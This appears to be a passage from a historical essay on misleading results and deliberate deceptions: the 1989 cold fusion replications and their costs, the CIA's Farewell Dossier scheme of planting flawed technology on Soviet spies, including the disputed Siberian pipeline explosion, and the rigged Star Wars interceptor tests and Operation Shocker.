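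Three successes in sixty attempts would be evidence against an effect that was easy to repeat. If half of all competent laboratories could reproduce it, about thirty should succeed. But in April 1989 outsiders could not count the attempts. Texas A&M called a press conference within two days of switching on its cell, while the first large collection of negative results came in Baltimore, 39 days after the Utah announcement. For several weeks, a follower who counted public reports would have seen a much larger share of the successes than of the failures.

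Laboratories also made false positives more likely by running several cells. If each cell has a 5% chance of a false positive, a group that runs ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. The remedy is to run as many control cells as test cells, but among the groups reporting excess heat, the panel found none that had done so.

An error rate of 5% was much too low for heat measurements anyway. The panel counted five groups with published or submitted results that had found excess heat and thirteen that had not. Among groups that had sent it unpublished reports, eleven had seen heat or bursts of heat in some cells and thirteen had not. Leaving out the Utah team, which was one of the first five, 15 of 41 groups (37%) had seen heat, when a 5% error rate would have produced about two. Either some cells really were producing excess heat, or this kind of measurement goes wrong far more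 than 5% of the time.

The evidence suggests that the positive results were errors. Panel members visited six laboratories between June and early July and never saw a cell that its owners claimed was producing excess heat at the time. Every positive report that they could study in detail had at least some of the faults on their list. When groups that saw heat gave their cells or materials to other laboratories, those laboratories usually failed to confirm it. Many groups had also copied the same open cell and calibration method, so their results were not independent. Fifteen laboratories with a shared bias provide little more evidence than one, and herding, the tendency to trust a result because others have reported it, weakens that evidence further.

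### A check that needed no recipe

Fusion should have left a much clearer sign than a slightly warm jar. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they produce a neutron and a light form of helium, and release 3.27 million electronvolts of energy. The rest of the time they nearly always produce a proton and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and release 4.03 million. The average is 3.65 million electronvolts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so a cell producing one watt by fusion needs

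1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second.

Half of these release a neutron, which makes nearly 10¹² neutrons per second. One metre away, about 7 million would pass through each square centimetre every second. By a rough estimate, an unshielded person there would absorb a little under one gray of radiation per hour, and four or five grays kill about half of those who receive no treatment. A few hours next to the jar could be fatal, and the Utah cells ran for days. The column What's New (2009) remarked that the cell would have killed the two chemists if they had been right.

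Anyone with a copy of the manuscript could have compared the neutron count with the heat on paper, without the right salt or palladium. Pons and Fleischmann had reported about 10,000 neutrons per second from each cubic centimetre of palladium, roughly a billion times too few to match their heat. At Caltech, the physicist Charles Barnes realised on the first afternoon that a cell emitting enough neutrons to match the heat would have set off the laboratory's alarms.

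Even the few neutrons in the Utah paper were doubtful. The chemists had inferred them from gamma rays, which water emits when it captures neutrons. Physicists at MIT measured the gamma rays from a known neutron source in water and found a different pattern. The peak in the Utah paper was narrower than the chemists' type of detector could produce. *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates* (Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues, 1989) describes MIT's own attempt, which found no excess heat, neutrons or tritium.

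Defenders could reply that the neutron check only ruled out the known form of fusion. Pons and Fleischmann had attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process. But even if every reaction in the palladium had produced tritium and no neutron directly, the fast-moving tritium would have struck nearby deuterium and produced about 10⁸ neutrons per second for each watt, which is easy to detect. Others proposed that the nuclei formed ordinary helium and passed their energy directly to the metal as heat. Helium should then have built up in the palladium, but laboratories that melted used rods and analysed the gas found none. Defenders therefore had to explain the missing products as well as find a new way for nuclei to overcome their repulsion.

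A better objection to the neutron searches was that a cell also emits no neutrons when it is not working, so a null result means most when the cell is producing heat. Few groups monitored both heat and neutrons. Michael Salamon and two other Utah physicists came closest to answering this objection by placing their detectors in Pons's laboratory for six weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fusion Claims Debunked?*. They saw no sign of any known fusion reaction. Pons replied that one cell had produced excess heat for two hours, but during a power failure, when the detectors were not working.

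Jones's weaker claim was harder to settle. His neutrons corresponded to about a trillionth of the rate needed for measurable heat, so stray neutrons from cosmic rays could hide or imitate them. A Yale and Brookhaven team with a more sensitive detector found no sign of them. *Negative Results and Positive Artifacts Observed in a Comprehensive Search for Neutrons* (Ewing, Butler and colleagues, 1989) describes a search that used three detectors underground to avoid cosmic rays. As the title indicates, the team still had to deal with false signals.

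### What it cost

In November 1989, the Department of Energy's panel reported that it had found no convincing evidence that the heat came from a nuclear process or would lead to a useful source of energy. It advised against any special funding but was willing to see modest support for well-designed experiments. The physicist Norman Ramsey, one of the panel's chairmen, insisted on a preamble conceding that the panel could not disprove every claim, because supporters could always say that an experiment had failed for unknown reasons.

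No reliable total exists for the cost. The panel wrote of "several tens of millions of dollars" in the United States, and Physics Today reported that the panel's working estimates were $30 million there and $40 million worldwide. The same article mentions failed attempts at hundreds of places in the United States and elsewhere. If 300 groups of five people each worked for two months, the total would be 250 person-years, or $25 million at $100,000 per person-year. These assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that the panel's figures are about the right size.

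Later programmes added to the bill:

| Effort | Years | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave of US experiments | 1989 | $30 million | Mostly negative |
| National Cold Fusion Institute, Utah | 1989–1991 | $4.5 million from the state | No proof of fusion |
| Japanese government programme | 1992–1997 | $20 million | Government gave up |
| IMRA laboratory, France | 1992–1998 | £12 million | Laboratory closed |
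| Google's re-examination | 2015–2019 | $10 million | No evidence of fusion |

These entries total about $85 million. In 1999, Voss thought the full cost, including salaries and equipment, might reach hundreds of millions, but he stressed that it was hard to estimate.

Utah's legislature approved the money for its institute on April 7, 1989, three days before the announcements from Texas and Georgia, so the state relied on the original claim, not on a replication. By late September the institute's director said that none of its experiments had shown signs of fusion, but it stayed open until June 1991. The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion* reported that outside reviewers found some excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it. By then Pons and Fleischmann no longer depended on Utah's support. A company linked to Toyota funded IMRA, where they continued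 their work from 1992.

Established fusion research lost little. The United States, the Soviet Union and Europe had spent perhaps $10 billion on it over 30 years, so $40 million equaled about six weeks of their average spending. A House subcommittee agreed to move $5 million from conventional fusion to cold fusion, but the full committee refused. By the rule that multiplies belief, diverted effort and time, a typical laboratory also lost little, because the time was short. Caltech's chemists spent about six weeks on cold fusion before returning to their usual research.

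### Why a few stayed

Most scientists who tried cold fusion had other work to return to, and the absence of the expected neutrons gave them a good reason to do so. Those who continued interpreted failed replications differently. The Bayesian calculation used earlier for a single announcement shows how far the two groups' conclusions could diverge as a result.

Two hypothetical chemists both start by giving cold fusion a 50% chance of being real, and both put the rate of false positives at 5%. The first expects a real effect to show up in 80% of laboratories. Each failure then multiplies the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, and after the thirteen failures in the panel's published group, the first chemist's estimate is below one in a hundred million. The second thinks the effect depends on some unknown property of the palladium and will appear in only 10% of laboratories. Each failure then multiplies the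 odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, and thirteen failures lower the second chemist's estimate only to about 33%.

The successes then raise the second chemist's belief again. If a real effect would appear in 10% of laboratories and a false one in 5%, each reported success doubles the odds. The four published successes outside the Utah team would raise the belief from 33% to almost 90%. So someone could correctly apply the rules of probability to four successes and thirteen failures and become more confident. The mistake would be the 5% estimate, which the panel's findings about calibration, recombination and missing controls suggest was far too low.

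Supporters had some evidence that the panel could not explain. A few groups had described bursts of heat large enough to boil the liquid, which seemed too big for a calibration error. The panel called the bursts "mysterious and perplexing," but it had received no written account of them. One laboratory that had reported such bursts saw no more after it switched to closed cells and better instruments. Supporters also argued that the laboratories that failed to replicate the result had used the wrong palladium, too little current or too little time. But the groups that reported excess heat had used palladium from various suppliers and a wide range of currents, and some had seen the heat within hours.

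Money and isolation also helped keep the field going. Voss notes that many researchers wanted valuable patents as well as scientific acceptance, which gave them a reason to hold back details that others needed for a fair test. Later claims, such as one for a cell filled with metal-coated plastic beads, also failed when outsiders tested them. Supporters blamed the poor results on a lack of funding and complained that journals would not publish their work.

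The Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again in 2004 at the researchers' request. According to Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005), its 18 reviewers were split on whether the evidence for excess power was compelling. That is a better result for supporters than the field's reputation suggests. But most reviewers, including those who accepted the excess power, said the effects could not be repeated reliably and had not grown in over a decade. Better instruments and more practice should normally make a real effect clearer.

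In 2015, Google's team of about 30 researchers began re-examining cold fusion because scientists might have dismissed it too early. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reported no evidence of the effect. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), the largest set of tests checked a separate Italian claim rather than the 1989 experiment. The team heated 420 samples of nickel powder and found no excess heat in any of them. For palladium, supporters had long said that fusion begins when the metal holds at least 0.875 hydrogen atoms per palladium atom. The team passed that level only twice in several dozen attempts, though it did learn more about how palladium absorbs hydrogen. Supporters therefore still have some room to argue that the right conditions have hardly been tested.

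Researchers now often call the subject low-energy nuclear reactions. In November 2021 ARPA-E, a US agency that funds speculative energy research, held a workshop on it, where Greco reviewed the two official verdicts (*Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, 2021). Some of the newer work on deuterium-loaded metals avoids the original claim. In 2025 Curtis Berlinguette's laboratory in Canada, which had led the Google experiments, fired deuterium ions at a palladium target and found that loading the target with more deuterium by electrolysis raised the fusion rate by about 15%. The team detected the neutrons that fusion should produce. But the ions arrived with enough energy to fuse in the ordinary way, and the apparatus used far more power than it released.

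## Flawed technology planted on Soviet spies: the Farewell Dossier

Unlike the cold fusion case, where nobody meant to deceive the laboratories that tried to repeat the work, American intelligence set out in 1982 to deceive the Soviet Union by letting its spies collect technology with planted flaws. The Soviet Union had organised its copying of Western technology so carefully that the Americans could work out what to build from a leaked set of its documents.

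### A shopping list for stolen technology

In 1970 the Soviet government and the Communist Party's Central Committee set up Directorate T, a new KGB unit, to collect Western science and technology. Its operating arm, Line X, had officers at KGB stations abroad and in visiting Soviet delegations. Weiss recalls an agricultural delegation of 100 in which about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Line X became more important after March 1974, when President Nixon, after a study that Weiss led, barred the sale of the largest computers to Communist countries. Soviet computing was more than ten years behind, and Soviet engineers now had to design such machines themselves or rely on theft.

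The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development, gave the spies their targets. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) describes how the commission compiled requests from designers in twelve industries into a list that typically gave the item, the ministry that wanted it, the maximum price and the agency assigned to obtain it. One entry asked the KGB for documents on three models of the IBM 370 computer, which the Soviet Union was copying. The commission also approved more than 50,000 rubles, roughly $140,000, for documents on the American space shuttle's control system. Its fund for such purchases was about half a billion rubles a year.

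Weiss writes that Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements. The Pentagon's paper gives a lower figure, about one-third, but that is an annual rate for all the collecting agencies. The two figures may be compatible, because agents who obtained a third of the outstanding items each year would have 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of a given list after three years.

Soviet engineers took some of the stolen equipment apart to copy it. The Pentagon's paper estimates that they saved several hundred person-years of work by copying one American machine for testing memory chips. Factories also acquired large amounts of Western manufacturing equipment and used it in production. Before officials approved any major project, they compared it with the best Western technology. A planted flaw could therefore cause trouble well beyond the item that contained it if engineers copied the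 design or planners used it to decide what to attempt.

### What Vetrov gave the French

Vladimir Vetrov was a KGB engineer who evaluated the material that Line X sent home. He had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) recounts that a French electronics executive, Jacques Prévost, once helped him hide a drunken car accident from his superiors. Prévost also had ties to the DST, France's domestic security service. Vetrov later contacted Prévost and offered to spy for the French, who gave him the codename Farewell. From the spring of 1981 he handed over about 4,000 documents, some by exchanging shopping baskets with a French attaché's wife in a Moscow market.

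President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the CIA received the documents the following month. They included Directorate T's reports on which technology it had obtained and which it still wanted. They also named more than 200 Line X officers who were collecting technology from ten KGB stations, and gave more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited.

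Vetrov's spying ended in February 1982, when he killed a man in Moscow and stabbed his mistress, who survived. A court sentenced him to twelve years in prison, and the KGB later discovered his espionage. Weiss and Oleson date his execution to 1983, but other accounts give January 23, 1985. The later date seems more likely, because after his first trial in the autumn of 1982 the KGB still had to uncover the spying, interrogate him and try him again.

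### Products built to fail late

In January 1982, Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that they supply the Soviet officers with technology instead of expelling them, which would have been the usual response. Casey's team compared the shopping list with export licence applications and other intelligence. The applications presumably helped by showing what Soviet buyers had already tried to get legally, and from which companies.

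American companies then helped to prepare altered products. US officials had earlier tried a cruder substitution. When the Commerce Department discovered that Line X was buying an embargoed computer through a dummy company, officials intercepted the shipping container and filled it with sandbags, which the buyers would have noticed as soon as they opened it. The altered products had to look right and work at first. William Safire, who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, wrote in a 2004 column reprinted by the Taipei Times that the chips would pass Soviet quality tests and then fail in operation. By then, engineers might have installed them in many machines and would have less reason to suspect the supplier.

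Oleson repeats a story from the historian Derek Leebaert that the president of Texas Instruments agreed to let Soviet agents intercept one of the company's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam. The machine had been modified to work normally for only a few months. A faulty tester could do more harm than a faulty chip, because a factory would use the tester to judge every chip it made.

The last step was to put the products where Line X would find them. The FBI handled this in the United States and the CIA abroad. An unexpected gift might have made the KGB suspicious, but an officer who got exactly what Moscow had asked for, from a contact he already trusted, would see it as his own success and have a reason to defend it. According to Oleson, when a Soviet factory broke down, its manager took the blame, and the KGB answered complaints by insisting the technology was the best the West had.

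Casey told few people about the operation. He briefed the secretaries of state, defence and commerce and the director of the FBI, but kept it from Congress and from White House officials who favoured better relations with Moscow. His team also bypassed senior CIA officials who doubted the plan. The first shipments went out within a few months, but Vetrov was already in prison, so the CIA had lost the person best placed to report whether Directorate T had accepted the planted items. It may have had other sources, but Weiss does not mention any.

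### Which claims have evidence behind them

According to Weiss, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into service on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also writes that the Pentagon supplied misleading data on stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. He names no factories and gives no dates or quantities.

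Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force who served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff, gave a second insider account in his 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* summarises the memoir and reports that Reed obtained the CIA's approval to publish the details. Weiss's article had appeared in a CIA journal in 1996. Official approval makes it unlikely that the two men invented the operation, but it does not confirm every story in the memoir.

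The claims therefore deserve different degrees of confidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet agencies stole technology to order | Detailed US government figures; confirmation from a KGB veteran | Strong |
| Vetrov gave the West thousands of documents | Consistent accounts; the expulsions that followed | Strong |
| The CIA supplied altered products | Weiss and Reed, in accounts that the CIA approved | Fairly good |
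| The Pentagon released false technical data | Weiss; press reports from the 1980s | Fairly good |
| Chips, turbines and factory plans failed in Soviet use | Weiss, with no independent trace | Weak |
| Altered software blew up a pipeline | Reed, relying on Weiss | Very weak |
| The Soviet shuttle was a rejected NASA design | Weiss, apparently relying on a conversation | Contradicted by the dates |

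The press reports support only part of the story. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* summarised a report in Aviation Week that the Pentagon had falsified data on fast microchips, stealth aircraft and perhaps missile defence for more than two years. Aviation Week published details of the flawed technology in 1986, so the falsification may have begun only in 1983 or early 1984, well after the first shipments to Line X. Time pointed out that the false data also deceived Congress and the American public, and four senators raised the matter with a Senate committee.

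Little evidence would survive even if the operation had worked. According to Reed, officials wrote no memoranda of their discussions about how to use Vetrov's documents. Planted flaws would also have been hard to distinguish from ordinary ones in Soviet factories, which Weiss himself describes as badly organised, with poor quality control. A tractor factory could have stopped working in 1983 for many reasons, and an American official who knew that it had received a defective plan might easily have overestimated the plan's effect.

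The two insiders also disagree about whether the Soviets ever detected the programme. Weiss writes that they never did, while Reed writes that they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology.

### The Siberian pipeline

The most famous claim about the operation is that it blew up a gas pipeline. In Reed's account, the Soviet Union wanted software to control the pumps, turbines and valves of a new pipeline from Siberia. The United States refused to sell it, so the KGB sent an agent to steal it from a Canadian supplier. American intelligence, forewarned by Vetrov's documents, altered the software with Canadian help. It ran normally for four or five months and then raised the pressure far beyond what the pipeline's welds could withstand. The planners had expected leaks along the line, but Reed writes that American satellites detected the biggest non-nuclear explosion and fire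 ever seen from space. Air defence officers feared a missile launch or a small nuclear detonation until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry.

Safire's column brought the story to a wide audience in February 2004, shortly before Reed's book came out. It quotes Reed as saying that Weiss took another 20 years to tell him why there had been no need to worry. So Reed could have witnessed the alarm in Washington, but he learned its supposed cause from Weiss. Weiss's own article mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline, but no software or explosion. Weiss had died in November 2003, so he could not explain the difference.

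The dates do not fit well either. Safire puts the explosion in June 1982, and Reed told an interviewer that it happened that summer. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) puts it around Halloween. If the software ran for four or five months before a June explosion, Soviet engineers must have installed it in January or February. But Weiss made his proposal only in January, and the CIA still had to alter the software and let the KGB steal it. An explosion at the end of October would have moved the installation deadline to May or June, which is just about possible. But Soviet crews were still building the export pipeline to Western Europe in 1982.

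Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region at the time, gave a different explanation in *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, published in The Moscow Times. He remembered one large gas explosion that year, in April, about 50 km from Tobolsk. A government commission blamed the builders, who had left out a bend that would have let the pipe expand and the weights that should have held it down in marshy ground. On a warm day the pipe expanded and rose to the surface. At night it shrank and snapped, and the fire spread to a second pipe 12 metres away. Neither pipe was part of the export line. Nobody was hurt, but Chelyabinsk lost its gas for a day while crews repaired the damage.

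Pchelintsev had an obvious reason to deny that foreign sabotage had succeeded in his district, but his account gives a place, a cause and a consequence that others could check. Oleson writes that the explosion cost the Soviet Union billions of dollars in foreign currency, which is hard to reconcile with a one-day repair to a domestic line.

Historians and engineers have raised further doubts about the explosion. The political scientist Thomas Rid, whom Oleson quotes, found no press reports from 1982 confirming it, although there were reports of other Soviet pipeline accidents in the early 1980s. He concluded that the evidence was too thin to prove sabotage by software. A review of Rid's book in Inside Story adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the incident, and that experts thought it would have been almost impossible to hide such code in the simple software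 of 1982. V. D. Zakhmatov, a specialist in explosion safety who worked on Soviet pipelines in the 1980s, says that operators controlled most of them by hand and that the automatic equipment was mainly pneumatic. If he is right, the stolen program would have had little to control.

Oleson also mentions an anonymous source's claim that an engineer kept raising the pressure in a leaking pipe until a passing train ignited the gas. The account closely resembles a real disaster near Ufa in June 1989, which killed hundreds of people on two trains, so the source may have confused the two events.

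The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records, searched for US government documents about the explosion and had found none by 2013. Oleson wrote in 2024 that the government had still released nothing to confirm it. Most likely, American satellites detected an ordinary accident, perhaps the one near Tobolsk, and Weiss or Reed later connected it with a real programme of altered products. The pipeline story is therefore poor evidence of what planted flaws can achieve.

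### The Soviet shuttle

Weiss also writes that the Soviet space shuttle "was a rejected NASA design." His source was apparently a conversation with James Fletcher, NASA's administrator. Oleson repeats the claim and adds, wrongly, that the shuttle never flew. The Soviet shuttle, Buran, flew once, without a crew, on November 15, 1988. It circled the Earth twice and landed itself on a runway.

The operation came too late to influence Buran's shape. The Soviet leadership ordered work on a reusable spacecraft in February 1976. Its designers considered several layouts, including a wingless craft that would descend by parachute, and engineers who had worked on an earlier Soviet spaceplane preferred another shape. By the end of the 1970s they had settled on a delta-winged craft much like the American shuttle. Vetrov had not yet contacted the French, and Weiss did not make his proposal until 1982.

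Buran also resembled the design NASA had accepted, which first flew in April 1981. The largest difference was that Soviet engineers put the main engines on the launch rocket, Energia, instead of on the shuttle. This allowed the rocket to carry other heavy loads, as it did on its first flight in 1987.

Many historians think Soviet planners copied the American shuttle because they suspected it had a hidden military purpose. NASA had forecast as many as 60 flights a year at low cost. Soviet analysts, including some at an institute headed by the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, could not make sense of these figures. They reasoned that if the shuttle would not save money, the Americans must want it for something else, such as placing weapons in orbit or capturing Soviet satellites. Because they did not know which, the safest response was to build a vehicle with the same capabilities. Soviet planners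 therefore asked for a craft that could carry about 30 tonnes into orbit and bring 20 tonnes back.

Suspicion was probably not the only reason for Buran. Soviet leaders wanted to match the United States, and engineers could save work by following a layout that NASA had already tested and described in public documents. The suspicion also had some basis, since the US Air Force had influenced the size of the shuttle's cargo bay and wings. But the Soviet analysts were right about the shuttle's economics and probably drew the wrong conclusion from them. The American shuttle never made more than nine flights in a year, and it fell short of NASA's forecast mainly because the forecast was far too optimistic. Buran therefore has more in common with the Tu-144 than with the altered chips, since NASA's bad forecast helped persuade the Soviet Union to build a shuttle it did not need.

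Some false data may still have reached the programme. Oleson, relying on an online documentary, writes that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, told the KGB that the Americans might be feeding it shuttle data. Such data could have misled engineers about a particular component, but nobody has identified a component that was affected.

### Would the scheme have worked after exposure?

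Weiss argued that the plan could not lose, because exposure would make the Soviets distrust everything Line X had collected. That would be true only if Soviet engineers could not easily separate the good items from the bad. Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times that the KGB checked its secret purchases thoroughly. A quick inspection would miss a flaw that appeared only after months of use, but once engineers knew about the scheme, they could run a sample until it failed or compare it with one from another source. The East European intelligence services supplied about half of Line X's material, so a second sample may sometimes have been available. The journalist Alex French, whom Oleson quotes, makes the more modest argument that exposure would have delayed the Soviets by forcing them to test and retest each item. The length of the delay would depend on how much work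 each test took and what share of the items were false.

Weiss's argument also assumes that distrust would spread to material already in use. Safire writes that all the software the KGB had stolen for years came under suspicion, which stopped or delayed the work of thousands of technicians and scientists. He cites no Soviet source for this. Princeton CITP's *Safire*, a blog post published by the university's centre for technology policy on the day of the column, quoted the same sentence and warned that nothing yet corroborated the story. Anything stolen before 1982 predated the operation, so a KGB that learned when the operation had begun could still have trusted most of its collection.

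Rejecting stolen material would have hurt the Soviets only if they needed it. The Pentagon estimated that they acquired 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware each year, and used about a fifth of the documents and half of the hardware to transfer Western technology into military research. Rejecting everything would therefore have hurt them less than the totals suggest, but the loss would still have been serious.

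The most doubtful assumption is that the Soviets would have responded only with distrust. In The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier*, the journalist Matt Bivens asked what would have followed if the pipeline story were true. For the explosion to spread distrust, Soviet investigators would have had to trace it to stolen American technology. They could then have protested at the United Nations or sabotaged an American pipeline in return. They might also have mistaken the blast for a nuclear attack. Altered chips and tractor plans carried much less risk. Even so, if the products had matched the shopping list too closely, the KGB could have realized that somebody had leaked it, and Vetrov would have suffered for it. His arrest for an unrelated crime, just as the operation began, largely removed this danger.

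Reed claims that the Soviets came to suspect everything, as the planners had intended, but none of these accounts quotes a Soviet engineer or official who describes throwing away sound material. Distrust is better documented in France, where by 1985 Mitterrand had come to suspect that Vetrov was a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would share its intelligence with Washington. Weiss says that Mitterrand dismissed the head of the DST because of this mistaken belief. Oleson says that Mitterrand was angry about leaks to the press, which he saw as an attempt to embarrass him.

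### Planted flaws and expelled spies

Western governments also used Vetrov's documents to remove the spies named in them. In April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials. Oleson reports that other countries expelled another 150 Line X officers over the next year, and that the KGB withdrew about 200 more before anyone could arrest or expel them. Weiss puts the number expelled or compromised at about 200 and writes that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. The expulsions required only the spies' names, so they would have had the same effect if every product that reached Moscow had been genuine.

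Using the documents to expel Soviet officers conflicted with using them to plant altered products, because each expulsion closed a channel for the products. According to Oleson, Weiss told the FBI's director when it was safe to start moving against Line X's sources. If the shipments began in the spring of 1982 and the large expulsions a year later, the planting could continue undisturbed for only about a year. Safire dates the order to dismantle the network to 1984, which would allow about two years.

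A planted flaw could delay only the people who used the item, and only until they found the fault, whereas expelling an experienced officer cut off everything he would have collected, most of it genuine. The expulsions are also much better documented than the planted flaws. If a shortage of Western technology hurt the Soviet Union in the mid-1980s, the expulsions and tighter export controls are more likely causes than the flaws. Soviet industry also had other serious problems, including a fall in oil prices in 1986 that reduced the country's foreign earnings.

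Even the expulsions may have done less than Weiss suggests. In September 1985, more than two years after France acted, the Pentagon still described Soviet collection as massive and expected the Soviet Union to depend on Western innovation into the 1990s. The Pentagon had an interest in stressing the threat, and most of its figures came from before the expulsions. But Line X was only one of several collectors. The Military-Industrial Commission also assigned items on its list to military intelligence, at least four other Soviet agencies and the East European services, and Weiss concedes that some military intelligence officers escaped exposure.

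## Other planted designs and staged tests, and how some backfired

A false lead can help the follower, though Weiss believed the Farewell plan could not lose. The follower may repair the planted flaw, solve a problem the leader had given up on, or expand a programme it would otherwise have kept small. Three American deceptions and a mistaken announcement in Argentina help show when this happens.

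### Missile-defence tests

In 1983 and 1984 the US Army ran four tests of an interceptor designed to destroy a missile by colliding with it. Earlier interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they could not steer accurately enough to hit their targets, according to *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article by Army historians in The Eagle. A hit would therefore have been good evidence that a new kind of defence was possible. The tests overlapped with the start of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", President Reagan's programme for a shield against Soviet missiles.

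In August 1993 four former Reagan administration officials alleged that the Pentagon had rigged the fourth test, the only success. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, they also claimed that the wider deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. Caspar Weinberger, who was defence secretary when the test took place, denied the allegation, and The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reported that the defence secretary in 1993 had ordered an investigation. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, also examined the records. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan had existed but found that the hit in the fourth test was real.

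| Test | What officials planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Blow up the target after a near miss, so that it looked like a hit | The interceptor missed by too much for the trick to work |
| Third | No deception, as officials had dropped the plan | Another miss |
| Fourth | Make the target easier for the interceptor's heat sensor to find | A real collision, which destroyed the target |

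Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994) says the plan aimed to change the Soviet view of American missile defence, affect arms talks and influence Soviet spending on countermeasures. The Pentagon did not tell Congress about the plan or the changes to the fourth target. GAO still concluded that the Pentagon had not misrepresented the result. Senator David Pryor, who had requested the inquiry, remained convinced that those changes were part of a pattern of deception. Mitchell (1997) goes further in *Two-Way Deception Traffic on the Road to Theater High Altitude Area Defense*, writing that officials routinely rigged missile-defence experiments. GAO is more reliable on these four tests because it checked the data from the collision, but its findings do not rule out deception in the rest of the programme.

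Since the fake hit never took place, it cannot have misled anyone. But the Soviet Union did respond to the wider SDI programme, whose supporters had promised far more than they could deliver. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs this response from the papers of a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry. In the third quarter of 1983 the Military-Industrial Commission planned about 20 meetings, none on SDI. A Soviet study soon afterwards concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

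The Soviet defence industry nevertheless used SDI to ask for money. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. It also ordered a laser spacecraft called Skif to fly in 1986, although engineers could have only a mock-up ready by then. The industry wanted to show that it could build such things. The mock-up, which by then carried some working equipment, took off in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit.

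Podvig thinks it unlikely that all this put any measurable strain on the Soviet economy. Most of the projects predated SDI, and most of the others never got beyond paper. His evidence is much better than that behind the unnamed officials' claim of tens of billions of dollars. SDI also encouraged work on the missiles it was supposed to make useless. By 1987 Soviet planners had turned to cheaper ways of getting missiles past a shield. The Soviet Union tested one of these, a gliding warhead, in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 as an answer to newer American defences.

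Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, rejects the idea that the programme was a planned trick, writing in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that "there was no sting, there was no plan." He says military advisers told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that his country was four to five years behind in research on space-based defences, while leading Soviet scientists were sceptical of the idea. Yonas wonders whether false data from the Farewell operation caused the advisers' alarm. But weapons builders who wanted funds also had reason to exaggerate. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, adds that Soviet officials feared the Americans would use space lasers to attack targets on the ground, whether or not the shield worked.

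The exaggeration may have hurt the United States too. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

### Operation Shocker

In 1959 the FBI and the Defense Department began Operation Shocker, in which an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, pretended to sell secrets to Soviet intelligence. The journalist David Wise describes the operation in his book *Cassidy's Run*. According to Kirkus Reviews, its main purposes were to expose Soviet spies, learn how they worked, and keep them too busy to recruit real traitors. The spies' questions would also show what Moscow did not know. Cassidy first passed information about a nuclear power plant, and began passing information about nerve gas only after he moved to Edgewood, the army's chemical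 weapons centre in Maryland.

Publishers Weekly's *Cassidy's Run* describes the material Cassidy then passed as partly genuine, partly fake, and meant to sidetrack the Soviet chemical weapons programme. In Wise's account, American chemists had tried and failed to turn a new nerve agent into a usable weapon, but Cassidy's documents implied that they had succeeded. The planners hoped that Soviet chemists would waste years trying to match a weapon that did not exist.

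The plan assumed that Soviet chemists would fail where the Americans had failed. The documents also had to contain a good deal of genuine research because experts would read them, and those experts could use the research even if the central claim was false. From the early 1970s the Soviet Union developed new and more powerful nerve agents. Penguin Random House's summary of *Cassidy's Run* (2000) says only that the operation "could have spurred" this work.

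That caution is justified. The dates fit, but Soviet chemists had been working on nerve agents since the Soviet Union captured German research and equipment at the end of the Second World War. The United States did have a large chemical arsenal and was trying to improve it, so Moscow had reason to continue its research regardless of what Cassidy passed on. Nobody has published a Soviet document that traces the new agents to his material. The operation itself is much better established. It exposed ten Soviet spies, and two FBI agents died when their plane crashed while they were following a suspect.

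The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff made a similar argument about biological weapons in 2000. President Nixon renounced these weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. But Garthoff wrote that American counter-intelligence fed Moscow false reports that the work was continuing in secret. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own hidden programme.

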